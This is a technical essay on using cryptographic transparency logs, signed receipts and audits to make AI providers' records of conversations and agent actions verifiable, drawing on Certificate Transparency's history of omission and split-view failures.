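To open the commitment later, the provider reveals both $r$ and $e$, and the auditor recomputes $c$. Nobody can test guesses about $e$ without knowing $r$. The log would still reveal how many interactions the provider had and roughly when, which some companies would consider a trade secret. Combining many commitments under one published hash would hide some of this, but outsiders could then no longer count the entries.

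If the provider loses or deletes a conversation after logging it, its commitment stays in the public log. An auditor who asks for entry 512,000 and receives nothing knows that the provider once had a record and can no longer produce it.

Standards writers have begun to specify what a log record should contain. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for a whole session, including the messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning. The record is signed so that its owner can register it with a public log. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) defines a separate record for each action, made up mostly of hashes. It includes hashes of what the agent received, the outcome, and the input and output of every tool call, along with the time and a sequence number.

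Emirdag requires a record only for a "material action". The draft lists five kinds: moving money, changing a contract, handling regulated data, making a decision that affects someone's rights or interests, and committing an outside system to something hard to undo. Operators should also include any other autonomous action with consequences that outsiders can observe. This definition suits an agent that makes payments, but it might not cover a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, and the company that runs the chatbot would decide whether it does. A log could therefore include every material action and still lack the conversations that matter most to an investigator.

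### Who would run the log

If a provider runs its own log, outsiders can check it with the same proofs, but the provider could refuse their requests or keep two versions of the log. Certificate Transparency spreads this risk over many operators, including browser makers and certificate authorities, and an authority usually submits each certificate to at least two logs.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the closest thing to a standard for other kinds of record. The IETF published its architecture in June 2026. It was written mainly for software, so that a carmaker, for example, can check where each component in its vehicles came from, but anyone with a recognised signing key can register a statement about anything.

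In SCITT, the party that makes a statement, called the issuer, signs it and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service verifies the signature, applies its own published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a signed inclusion proof. If a statement is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer can sign and register a hash of it instead. An AI provider could therefore use SCITT without sending the service any conversations.

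SCITT is well advanced, but its use for AI is at an early stage. By late November 2026, the working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed the architecture as a Proposed Standard, the IETF's first grade of formal standard. A companion document on how software should communicate with SCITT services was with the editors, awaiting publication. The page also lists 39 related drafts, many of them about AI agents. They include Kamimura's scheme for logging refusals and Emirdag's draft. The drafts are individual submissions, and the working group has adopted none of them.

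In Emirdag's version, the company that runs the agent is the issuer, and an independent custodian with no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves runs the log. This division is sensible because the company would need the custodian's help to remove an embarrassing entry. Emirdag also requires the custodian to check the sequence numbers for gaps, but the company's own software captures the actions, so an action that the software skips leaves no gap.

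Moving the log to an independent custodian addresses a dishonest log operator, but an AI provider that logs selectively is a dishonest submitter. Crosby and Wallach's log is meant to stay trustworthy even if its operator is not, but they have to trust whoever submits an event to behave correctly at that moment. Once the event is in the log, the submitter and the operator cannot hide it even if they conspire. Browsers create the pressure to submit certificates, whereas for AI the provider under suspicion decides what to submit.

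Zhang's system has a similar limit, because it guarantees a complete record only if the recording program works correctly. Someone with full control of the computer, as an AI provider has over its own servers, could stop the recorder, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree.

A public log can also carry evidence that comes from elsewhere. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) describes a gateway between AI clients and a database that records every access. Doğru proposes comparing the gateway's records over a period with the database's own activity counters, then registering the result with a SCITT service, including any activity that has no matching record. The counters reveal omissions, and the log only stops anyone from quietly changing the result afterwards. Doğru warns that one company often runs both the gateway and the database,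 and can then suppress the counters too.

### Browsers refuse unlogged certificates

The SCITT standard states that an issuer can "selectively submit some but not all the Statements they issue", and its remedy is that people should refuse any statement without proof of registration. Certificate Transparency works the same way, and its history shows how important that refusal is.

Chrome first applied the rule in 2015, to a class of certificates that authorities issue only after extra checks on the owner. In June 2016 it extended the rule to all new certificates from Symantec, a large authority that had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Since April 2018 Chrome has applied the rule to new certificates from every public authority. Safari enforces a similar rule, and the desktop version of Firefox began to in February 2025.

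A certificate authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but if an online shop buys that certificate, its customers' browsers will reject it. The shop will complain within minutes, and the authority will lose business. Nobody has to investigate the authority or prove that it meant to hide anything.

An AI answer works whether or not the provider logged it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can't tell from the reply whether the provider left the exchange out of its log. Some users, such as a man who asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph, would even prefer no record, and wouldn't reject the image for lacking an inclusion promise.

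An online shop also presents its certificate to every visitor for months, so an unlogged certificate would fail the same check thousands of times. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who uses it once. Software would have to reject an unlogged answer before displaying it, and the provider of a public chat service typically writes that software itself.

This pressure could work for some uses of AI. A company that calls a model through an API could automatically discard any reply that lacks an inclusion promise. It would have to pay for the discarded replies, though, while much of the benefit would go to the public. The pressure could work better on agents, because many of their actions need someone else's cooperation. A bank could refuse a payment order from an agent unless the order came with proof that the agent's operator had logged it. If most banks did so, unlogged payment orders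 would become as useless as unlogged certificates. Most of the actions on Emirdag's list involve another party that could insist on such proof, but dangerous advice to a person and a company's private use of its own model do not.

Browsers require each certificate to come with proof that a log operator promised to log it, so they don't have to find omissions themselves. Governments could make logging a legal duty for AI providers, and the threat of fines would give providers a reason to comply, but a regulator could punish an omission only after finding it.

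### Few outsiders would recognise a missing conversation

Certificate monitors search the log for entries that should not be there. An auditor of an AI provider needs to find interactions that are missing from the log, which Certificate Transparency gives monitors no way to do. It relies on browsers to reject unlogged certificates and on monitors to read the logs.

Reading the log works well for certificates because someone outside the authority knows what the log should contain. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, and it can find any others issued in its name with a simple search, because each entry shows the name in plain text. This openness has a drawback even for certificates, since the names of websites that a company uses only internally become searchable once an authority logs their certificates.

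In an AI log made of commitments, outsiders would see only random-looking strings, and nobody could search it for a name or a topic. A woman whose photograph someone altered with Grok may not know about the request. Even if she suspected it, she couldn't find the entry or tell whether one exists.

The person who made the request could check for an omission if the provider gave them the random string $r$ at the time. They could compute the commitment and look for it in the log, and a missing entry would be evidence that the provider had left the interaction out. This requires a user who keeps the string, checks the log and wants the omission to come to light. When a provider's own staff use a model, or when the provider runs agents entirely inside its own systems, there may be no outside participant who could notice a missing entry.

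## Omitted entries and split views: inclusion promises, gossip and outside audits

Even if an AI provider submitted every interaction to a public log, outsiders would still depend on the log's operator to add the entries and show everyone the same log. Inclusion and consistency proofs don't remove this dependence, because they check entries only against tree heads that the operator has signed. A dishonest operator can promise to add an entry and then omit it, or show different versions of the log to different audiences. The engineers behind Certificate Transparency have worked on both problems for over a decade and discuss their logs' failures on public mailing lists.

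### A signed promise and no entry

In an omission attack, a log operator signs an inclusion promise for a certificate but never adds it to the log. Suppose an attacker gets a false certificate for a bank from a dishonest authority, along with promises from dishonest log operators. A customer's browser finds valid signatures on the promises and connects to the attacker's site. The bank's monitor downloads the complete logs but raises no alarm, because the false certificate is not in them.

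The usual proofs still work for everything in the log. The operator could not produce an inclusion proof for the false certificate, but the monitor would have to know about the certificate to ask for one. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) explain in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that the evidence against the operator is the signed promise together with the failed request for a proof. In this example, only the customer's browser has received the promise.

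Browsers make the attack harder by requiring promises from at least two operators, so an attacker would need two of them to cooperate. Treitz and Künnemann count seven or eight operators that the major browsers trust.

### The 24-hour window

Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK* that the 24-hour deadline lets a certificate authority issue a certificate as soon as it has the inclusion promise. The operator can then do the slower work of updating the tree.

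During those hours, a missing entry is not evidence of anything. An attacker can use a false certificate for one afternoon and finish before the entry is overdue. To check the promise, a browser would have to store it and query the log the next day. In *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018), Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitor called Cert Spotter, describes how a malicious website could send the browser so many genuine certificates that it runs out of storage and discards the false one unchecked.

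Philippe Boneff notes, in a discussion started by Ayer (2026), *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, that some newer logs avoid the delay between promise and inclusion by adding each entry before signing the promise. An AI log could do the same, and the provider would release an answer only once the log held its entry. If the log instead had 24 hours to add each entry, a provider that ran its own log would have a day to decide which promises to keep.

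Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what proves a missed deadline. Ayer had found entries in a new log whose timestamps implied that the operator had added them too late. The operator replied that it had never given anyone promises for those entries. Ayer argued that a signed tree head covering the entries should be proof enough, since outsiders would otherwise have to take the operator's word for it. Boneff was not convinced that a timestamp proves a promise existed.

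### Two logs of the same size

In a split view, the operator includes an entry in one version of the log and leaves it out of another. Suppose a user's embarrassing conversation with a chatbot becomes entry $e_6$ of eight. The operator shows the user a log that contains $e_6$ and shows the auditor one with a harmless entry, $x_6$, in its place. The hashes in this drawing are invented.

```
     Shown to the user              Shown to the auditor

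     size: 8                        size: 8
     root: 7c1e...                  root: b290...
      _____|_____                    _____|_____
     |           |                  |           |
    N14         N58                N14         M58
     |           |                  |           |
 e1 e2 e3 e4  e5 e6 e7 e8       e1 e2 e3 e4  e5 x6 e7 e8
```

The user receives a valid inclusion proof for $e_6$. The auditor downloads all eight entries, recomputes the root and finds that it matches the tree head. As the two logs grow, the operator can give each person valid consistency proofs for the version that person has already seen.

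The operator has to prevent the user and the auditor from ever comparing tree heads. If they do, they will find two signed tree heads with different roots for the same eight-entry log, which is proof of misconduct. If the tree heads are for different sizes, either person can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator will be unable to provide.

For websites, the worry is an attacker who controls both a log and the network. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) gives the example of a government that intercepts its citizens' traffic and shows the log entry for its false certificate only to them.

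### Passing tree heads around

Gossip is the obvious remedy for split views. It has four steps.

1. A browser obtains a tree head from the log's operator.
2. It passes the tree head to someone else, such as a monitor.
3. The monitor fetches its own latest tree head and asks the operator for a consistency proof between the two.
4. If the operator cannot supply one, the monitor publishes both signed tree heads.

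The difficulty is getting the tree head from the browser to the monitor. Treitz and Künnemann point out that browsers have no standard way to contact each other, and that home routers and firewalls hinder direct connections. One proposal had browsers give tree heads to the websites they visited, which would pass them on. Another had each browser report to a trusted auditor. Browser makers adopted neither, and the IETF's draft on gossip expired in 2018.

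*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that routers and similar network equipment collect the tree heads that pass through them, so users would not have to do anything. If the operator can't tell which connections the equipment covers, it can't show anyone a second version of the log without risking detection. The tree heads would have to travel unencrypted so that the equipment could read them.

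Gossip can also reduce users' privacy. A tree head reveals nothing about a person if thousands of others hold the same one, but Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could make a unique tree head for each certificate that a browser asks about. When the browser later asked for a consistency proof from that tree head, the operator would know which website the user had visited. As a partial fix, Ayer describes limiting how many tree heads an operator may sign. If an operator signed one an hour and each was valid for two weeks, only 336 would be in circulation, so asking about one would reveal very little.

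### Witnesses

A witness is an outside party that countersigns tree heads so that users don't have to compare them. According to the developers' site, transparency.dev, a witness signs a new tree head only after verifying that it is consistent with those it signed before. An honest witness that has signed one version of a split log will therefore refuse to sign the other.

Suppose a log has five witnesses, and people accept only tree heads with at least three countersignatures. Any two groups of three witnesses share at least one member, so an operator who wanted people to accept two conflicting versions of the log would need at least one witness to sign both. In general, with $n$ witnesses and $k$ required signatures, at least $2k - n$ witnesses would have to sign both. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) formally defines split views and proves that a gossip protocol can prevent them.

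Witnesses don't reduce users' privacy, because they receive only tree heads, which don't reveal who looked up what. However, the operator has to wait for enough witnesses to reply, and someone has to run them. According to transparency.dev, Google runs test witnesses and is still preparing its production witness.

A witness does not read the log's entries. *CLL* (2026), an Internet-Draft that includes a role for witnesses, treats entries as opaque, and the entries will usually be hashes of records held elsewhere. If the operator omits an interaction but shows everyone the same log, every honest witness will countersign that log.

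### Why browsers don't check for themselves

A browser could detect an omission by asking the log's operator for an inclusion proof for each certificate it receives. Treitz and Künnemann found that Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Brave do not do this. The main reason is privacy, because each certificate names a website and a browser that checked every one would gradually reveal its user's browsing history to the log operators. Ayer adds that the logs couldn't handle requests from every browser for every connection. Most users would also be confused by an error message about a misbehaving log.

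Meiklejohn and colleagues, who all worked at Google, compared proposals for checking more privately.

| How the browser checks | What others learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It asks the log's operator directly | The operator learns which sites the user visits | The loss of privacy itself |
| It asks through a proxy | The operator sees the certificate but not who asked | The proxy and the operator might cooperate, and Google has both a browser and logs |
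| It asks through the server that looks up website addresses | That server already knows most of the sites | A delayed check may go through a different server |
| It uses private information retrieval, which hides the entry it is looking up | Almost nothing | Two independent servers must hold identical copies of the log |
| It keeps a copy of every log | Nothing | The logs hold billions of certificates |
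| It reads an inclusion proof inside the certificate | Little, if many certificates share a tree head | Website owners might wait a day for a new certificate |

Private information retrieval is the most promising of these for privacy, and it is becoming more efficient. In one test on a log of 268 million certificates, a lookup took the server about a second and used six kilobytes of data. However, Meiklejohn and colleagues found that many proposals cover the lookup but not how a browser could privately report a certificate missing from the log.

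They also compare the problem with checking for revoked certificates. An authority can publish a list of every certificate it has revoked, and a browser can download a compressed copy, but nobody can publish such a list for certificates missing from a log.

### Chrome's random checks

Google settled for checking a small sample. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes the scheme, which covers Chrome users who have agreed to send Google extra security data.

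1. Chrome connects to a website and verifies the signatures on the inclusion promises.
2. If it does not remember these promises from an earlier connection, it draws a random number to decide whether to audit them.
3. If it selects them, it uploads the certificate and the promises to Google.
4. Google looks for the certificate in its own copies of the logs and raises an alert if an operator has broken its promise.

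The log operators learn nothing about the user, but Google learns that the user visited the site. In 2021 DeBlasio, in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a more private version for everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Google's protection against dangerous websites. Here Chrome sends only the first part of a hash. Google returns the rest of every known hash that begins the same way, and Chrome looks for its own among them. It uploads the certificate only if the hash is missing. Chromium's *sct_reporting_service.cc* (2020), part of the browser's source code, limits each browser to three such uploads ever. Users who switch off Safe Browsing take no part, as DeBlasio confirmed in 2023 in a thread begun by Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*

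The more private version hides less than its designers intended. Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, pointed out that the designers had overlooked differences in websites' popularity. Over 95 percent of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so Google could usually narrow the site down to about two candidates. DeBlasio agreed that this was an oversight but considered the loss of privacy small, partly because Chrome audits so few connections.

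Chrome's sampling rate is one in 10,000, and most users will make few audits or none. Treitz and Künnemann give a formula for the chance of catching an attack. If each participating browser audits a certificate with probability $p$, and the attacker shows a false certificate to $n$ such browsers, the chance that at least one audits it is

$1 - (1 - p)^n$

At Chrome's rate, an attack on one person has a 0.01 percent chance of being detected, an attack on 1,000 people has a 9.5 percent chance, and an attack on 100,000 people is almost certain to be detected. Stark and Thompson acknowledge that an attacker who controls the network could lower the chance of detection by working out which users have opted in and either not attacking them or blocking their reports.

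DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for catching accidental faults. Protecting against targeted attacks would require a sampling rate several orders of magnitude higher, which the present scheme could not provide without harming users' privacy.

### Who can be blamed?

In September 2026, Treitz and Künnemann published a formal analysis of what these remedies guarantee. They wrote rules describing how authorities, log operators, monitors and browsers behave, and gave them to Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model. The attacker controls the network and can take over some of the parties, but cannot forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.

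They tested for accountability, which requires that if a browser accepts a false certificate, the available evidence identifies everyone who caused this and implicates no one innocent. This is stricter than detecting that something has gone wrong, and it suits a system meant to expose bad certificate authorities.

The main results assume an honest monitor that has learned from website owners which certificates are genuine. They also assume that the attacker cannot interfere with communication between the monitor and a log, and they apply only to certificates that someone checks.

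| Design | If the logs are honest | If the logs may be dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor can identify a dishonest authority | It cannot |
| With auditing of promises | It can | It can, and it can also identify a log operator that hid an entry |
| With gossip | It can | It can identify an operator that showed two versions, but not a dishonest authority |

Plain Certificate Transparency fails because of the omission attack. A Tamarin analysis showed that a dishonest authority and a dishonest log operator can together get a browser to accept a false certificate while hiding the entry from the monitor. Auditing removes the need to trust the operator because the browser sends the monitor the certificate itself, signed by the authority, so the monitor has the evidence whatever the log contains.

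Gossip gives the monitor only tree heads. If the operator leaves a certificate out of every version of the log, the tree heads will still match. Comparing them shows that everyone sees the same log, but not that the log is complete.

Treitz and Künnemann assumed, in gossip's favor, that each browser obtains an inclusion proof before it passes on its tree head. An operator that hides the entry from the monitor then has to keep two versions of the log, which gossip exposes. Gossip reveals that the operator lied, but the monitor has only hashes, which can't be used to determine whether the hidden certificate was false or harmless, and so whether an authority did anything wrong. The assumption also removes most of gossip's privacy advantage, because the browser has to tell the operator which certificate it wants a proof for.

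The auditing result depends heavily on the monitor being honest. A dishonest monitor could ignore a false certificate it received, and nobody else could tell that it had seen the evidence. Treitz and Künnemann sketch a remedy in which the monitor gives the browser a signed acknowledgement. In practice, Chrome sends its reports only to Google, which also runs some of the logs. Google's auditing therefore reduces the need to trust other log operators, but users have to trust Google instead.

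### How certificate logs have failed

Certificate log operators have broken inclusion promises and published inconsistent tree heads several times. Their explanations suggest these were accidents, but the cases show which failures outsiders can detect and how.

Ayer's *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (November 2020) reported something very close to a split view. TrustAsia's log had signed a tree head for 228,935 entries with a root beginning `5BNLr36A`, but the entries Ayer's monitor had downloaded gave a root beginning `kuX66A0I` at that size. Kurt Roeckx, another observer, found from tree heads he had saved that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier. TrustAsia had copied its live system for a stress test and then accidentally connected a test machine to the live system, so some new entries went into the copied database. Chrome retired the log. In 2016, the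 authority Izenpe used one key for both a test log and a production log with different contents, as its staff explained in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016).

In June 2021 a single flipped bit ruined a log called Yeti 2022, according to Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Cert Spotter recomputed the root over 65,569,149 entries and found that it did not match the signed tree head. The log's operator had already signed the wrong root and could not repair the log. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected people browsing the web. Another Yeti log suffered unrecoverable errors in 2025, according to Ibarra Lopez's *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (2025). IPng, a newer log operator, retired a log that year after a software bug put wrong data into its tree.

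Outsiders can also detect late entries. In October 2024, Ayer reported in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* that a log run by Sectigo, a large certificate authority, was adding entries about 28 hours after promising to include them. Chrome's auditing had also caught the delay, but Sectigo first learned of it from Ayer's email. It stopped accepting submissions and cleared the backlog within two days. When the log had problems again in 2025, Sectigo restricted submissions to avoid missing the deadline for adding entries, as it explains in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* (2025). An AI provider whose log restricted submissions would have to delay its answers or send them without a promise of inclusion.

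Outsiders found these faults by examining tree heads, entries and timestamps that the logs had published. Entries that never reach a log are much harder to find. On 9 January 2024, Chrome's monitoring found several inclusion promises that Sectigo's Mammoth 2024 H1 log had not met on time, including two for certificates that were still missing. Sectigo found that a lack of disk space had corrupted the database, and it could not recover the log. Chrome announced that it would stop relying on the log (Ibarra Lopez, 2024, *Announcing the retirement of Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 Log*).

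Matt Palmer replied that any number of other entries might be missing, and that nobody could know how many or which certificates they were for. Google knew of two because it had evidence that the log had promised to include them. Ayer pointed out that Chrome would still require a promise from another log in good standing, so the affected certificates should be recorded elsewhere. An AI provider could get similar protection against a log's failure by submitting each interaction to two independent logs.

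### What carries over to AI logs

An AI provider's log should have witnesses, because without them the provider could show one log to a regulator and another to users, and both logs would pass every check. Witnesses would need only the tree heads, so no conversations would leave the provider.

Witnesses would not notice if the log's operator left out a thousand of a day's million interactions. Outsiders could find omissions if the operator had signed a promise to log each interaction and the provider had passed the promises on with its answers. If they checked one promise in 10,000 at random, they would have a 9.5 percent chance of finding at least one omission that day, and if they checked one in a hundred, they would almost certainly find one. For 50 hidden images, the chances of finding at least one would be 0.5 percent and 39 percent, respectively.

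These figures assume that the operator can't predict which promises people will check. If the people who ask for dangerous material never check theirs, the provider can hide those interactions without being caught, at any sampling rate. The calculation also leaves out interactions that the provider never submitted, because they have no promise to check.

Privacy is less of an obstacle here than for browsers. Looking up a certificate's hash can reveal which website a user visited, because the hash leads to a public entry that names the site. An AI log would instead hold commitments that reveal nothing about the conversation. If the provider runs the log, it already knows who asked what. If an independent custodian runs it, the custodian learns that someone is checking an entry and perhaps their network address, but not what they discussed. A user's software could therefore check every promise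 it received, which is impractical for any major browser.

A user can still lose some privacy by reporting an omission. The signed promise and the operator's failure to produce an inclusion proof show that the operator left an entry out. To learn whether that entry recorded a recipe or instructions for making a weapon, an investigator would also need the user to hand over the conversation and the random string used in its commitment.

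## Receipts held by users and by the services an AI calls

An AI provider could give users signed receipts for their interactions, which it could not take back if it later left those interactions out of its log. The mail services, banks and databases that AI agents call could also supply evidence of their own interactions with the agents. None of these parties would see the whole log, but each could search it for interactions they know took place, which an auditor who has only the log cannot do.

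### A request, an answer and a receipt

An inclusion promise already serves as a receipt if it reaches the user along with the answer. A full protocol could run as follows.

1. The user's software makes up a random number and sends it with the request.
2. The provider generates the answer. It combines the user's random number, the request, the answer and the time into an entry $e$, picks a random string $r$ of its own, and computes the commitment $c = H(r || e)$.
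3. The provider signs a receipt that contains $c$, the time and a deadline for adding $c$ to the log. It sends the user the answer, $r$ and the receipt.
4. The software recomputes $c$ from the conversation, verifies the signature and stores everything.
5. After the deadline, the software asks for an inclusion proof for $c$.

If the proof is valid, the log holds a commitment to exactly the conversation the user had. If the provider logged an altered version instead, that version has a different commitment, and $c$ is missing from the log just as if the provider had logged nothing.

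A log's failure to reply proves little, because servers break down. But if the log's commitments are public, anyone can download all those covered by a tree head signed after the deadline, recompute the root and search for $c$. If $c$ is missing, the receipt and the tree head together prove the omission. If an independent custodian runs the log, the receipt should also include the custodian's inclusion promise. Otherwise the provider could blame the custodian for losing the entry, and nobody could tell which was at fault.

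The user includes a different random number in each request so that the provider has to log each interaction separately. Many people ask a chatbot the same short question, and without the random number, a provider could give two of them the same stored answer, the same $r$ and the same receipt. Both would then find their commitment in the log, even though it held only one entry.

Receipts also protect the provider. Users cannot forge its signature, so nobody can invent a conversation and credibly claim that the provider left it out of the log.

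### When no receipt arrives

A provider that wants to hide an interaction can send the answer without a receipt. The user then has only a copy of the conversation, which anyone could have typed, so the copy would not prove a complaint if the provider denied the interaction.

Withholding a receipt is riskier for the provider than quietly dropping a log entry, because the user's software can detect a missing receipt at once. The software could then refuse to display the answer, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates, or report the missing receipt to an outside body. One report would prove nothing, but thousands about the same kind of request would be hard to dismiss. These checks only work if someone other than the provider writes the software.

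The provider could also be required to promise a log entry before it sees the request, and so before it knows whether the user wants a recipe or a fake nude image of a colleague. The software would first send only a hash of the request combined with a random string, so that the provider could not guess the text. It would send the request itself only after the provider had signed a promise to log an entry for that hash. The provider could still log a false outcome, such as an error, but a user who had received an answer would know that the entry was wrong. This would add one round trip before each answer.

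### One signed root for each account

Chat records already serve as evidence in court. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, two lawsuits over harm that chatbots allegedly caused, submitted whole conversations to show that the products were defective. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have no cryptographic way to verify such records and depend on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that the company has not changed its logs.

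Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) gives each user a running receipt for their whole account. It hashes each question and its answer together with the model's settings, any uploaded files, the time and the hash of the previous exchange, so that a conversation forms a chain. If the user edits an old question or asks for a new answer, the chain branches and the original stays in place.

```
              account root (user and provider both sign)
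                 ____________|____________
                |                         |
         conversation 1            conversation 2
          ______|______                   |
         |             |                  |
     branch 1a     branch 1b          branch 2a
```

The last hash of every branch goes into a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the roots of all the conversation trees go into a tree for the account. The user's device needs to keep only the latest account root and its two signatures. After each answer, the provider sends the new exchange and a few hashes. The device checks that adding only this exchange to the old tree gives the new root, then signs it. If the provider later drops a conversation from the account, it can't reproduce a root that both parties signed.

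The provider might still show two devices different versions of the account. Suppose someone asks a question on a phone at two o'clock and opens a laptop at three. The provider gives the laptop a version of the account from one o'clock, which lacks the question. VCT detects this in two ways. If the provider adds the question in the next update, the laptop rejects it because the question dates from before three and should have arrived then. If the provider never delivers the question, the devices can detect the omission by exchanging their signed account roots over an encrypted channel. They must first fetch the latest updates and pause all chats, because otherwise two honest devices could hold different roots.

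Xing and colleagues' procedure for proving this to a third party is too lenient. It accepts any two validly signed account roots that differ, but an honest provider signs a new root after every exchange, so a user could present Monday's root and Tuesday's root as evidence of a split view. The third party should also let the provider show that the later root extends the earlier one.

Deletion is difficult for any complete log to handle, because users may want a conversation removed and may have a legal right to that. In VCT, the provider deletes the text and replaces the conversation's root with a hash of a deletion label, the old root and the time of deletion. The user then signs the resulting account root. A deleted conversation therefore looks different from one that never took place, and the provider cannot present its own omission as the user's deletion without the user's signature.

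VCT records a question only after the provider returns a valid answer, so requests that end in an error would need a separate record. Kamimura's rule would have logged those attempts.

The overhead is small. In a Python prototype, the cryptography for the main operations took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. For 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added about 190 bytes (0.9 percent) to storage.

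VCT lets users check their own accounts but doesn't give an auditor the total number of interactions. Xing and colleagues reject a single log for all users because conversations are private. The provider keeps the list of accounts, so an auditor who wanted to confirm a figure of a million interactions would have to trust that list or persuade a great many users to share their signed roots.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

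When an agent works alone for hours, its user sees little of what it does. The services it calls see their own part. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log listed three emails and the firm's mail gateway had recorded four. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every such service should sign a receipt for each call. The system, called Sello, works like this:

1. The agent calls a service and presents a token, a signed digital pass that also contains the public key of the agent's owner.
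2. The service verifies the token and carries out or refuses the action.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public append-only log.
5. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, verifies the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

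Neither the agent nor the company that runs it holds the services' signing keys, so neither can forge a receipt. If the mail service had signed four receipts, the owner could match them against the agent's log and find the fourth email.

Creating and checking receipts is fast enough to be practical. On a laptop with a simulated log, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte receipt, and the owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These times exclude the network delay of sending a receipt to a real log, but the service can send it after replying to the agent.

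Figuera acknowledges that verifying receipts doesn't prove that none are missing. If the log holds twenty receipts for a token and its operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, may not support searching by token without extra infrastructure. An owner could download the entire log and search that copy, query several logs that hold the same receipts, or use a log that signs a statement that its search results are complete. Sello's first version includes none of these guarantees.

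An agent also leaves an empty record if it calls no service that issues receipts, and the owner cannot tell whether it was idle or worked without calling those services. Figuera suggests a partial remedy, in which chosen services issue a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds whether or not the agent calls them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was suppressing receipts. But whoever runs the agent could block the heartbeat traffic, and steady heartbeats would not reveal a call to a service outside the scheme.

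Sello protects an owner who distrusts the agent or the company running it. If an AI provider owns the agent, however, outsiders who distrust the provider have to rely on it to open the receipts, because it holds the only key. Figuera sketches a version in which a regulator has a second key. Even without one, an auditor could count receipts, because the token's hash and the service's identity remain readable. But the provider would have to disclose every token its agents had used, and it could leave some out. The auditor could avoid this problem by asking the mail service or the bank directly for its list of calls.

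No service issued Sello receipts when Figuera published the design in May 2026, and Figuera sees no reason for services to start without some new incentive. Regulators could require receipts, customers could pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems could refuse to settle transactions that lack them. Payment systems seem the best place to start, since they already record each transaction.

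### Customers who check their own balances

Cryptocurrency exchanges have already asked millions of customers to look for their own entries in a list of balances. An exchange holds its customers' coins, and an insolvent one can hide the shortfall by understating how much it owes. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, many others began to publish a proof of liabilities, which commits them to a list of all their customers' balances. They also show that they hold enough coins to cover the total.

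*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes Maxwell and Todd's original design for these proofs, a Merkle tree in which every node also stores the sum of the balances below it. Suppose four customers hold 5, 3, 2 and 10 coins. The total at the root should be 20, but the exchange has only 17 coins, so it leaves out the customer with 3. The tree is still valid, and its total of 17 makes the exchange appear solvent. Only the omitted customer can expose the fraud, by asking for an inclusion proof that the exchange cannot produce. Large exchanges such as Binance now prove the total with more advanced cryptography, but customers still have to check that their own balances are in the tree.

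An AI provider's log has the same weakness, so the exchanges offer some evidence of how many people would bother to check.

The clearest figures on how many users check their own records come from OKX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. City AM's *OKX says it holds $8.6 billion in Bitcoin, Ethereum and dollars* reports that by the company's fourth monthly proof, more than 175,000 people had visited the page and more than 90,000 had verified their own balances. OKX's *One Year of 'Don't Trust, Verify'* puts the number of users at over 50 million, so roughly 0.18 percent had checked, or somewhat more if OKX had fewer users at the time of the fourth proof. OKX (2024) later announced that over 1.5 million customers had "viewed and verified" its reserves. That is about 3 percent of 50 million, but the figure covers 19 monthly reports and does not separate people who ran a check from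 people who looked at a page.

All of these figures come from the exchange itself. They may overstate what to expect from AI users, because an exchange's customers have money at stake. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe has almost no reason to care whether the provider logged it.

### How many people need to check

A small share can be enough if the provider omits many interactions. The formula for Chrome's random checks applies here too. If the provider omits $m$ interactions, and the user in each one checks with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one user discovers an omission is

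$1 - (1 - q)^m$

| Interactions omitted | 0.1% of users check | 1% check | 10% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a given rate of checking, a provider that omits 1,000 interactions runs the same risk of discovery whether it handled a million that day or a billion. The risk also grows over time. If 1 percent of users check, a provider that omits ten interactions a day has a 9.6 percent chance of discovery on the first day and about a 95 percent chance within a month.

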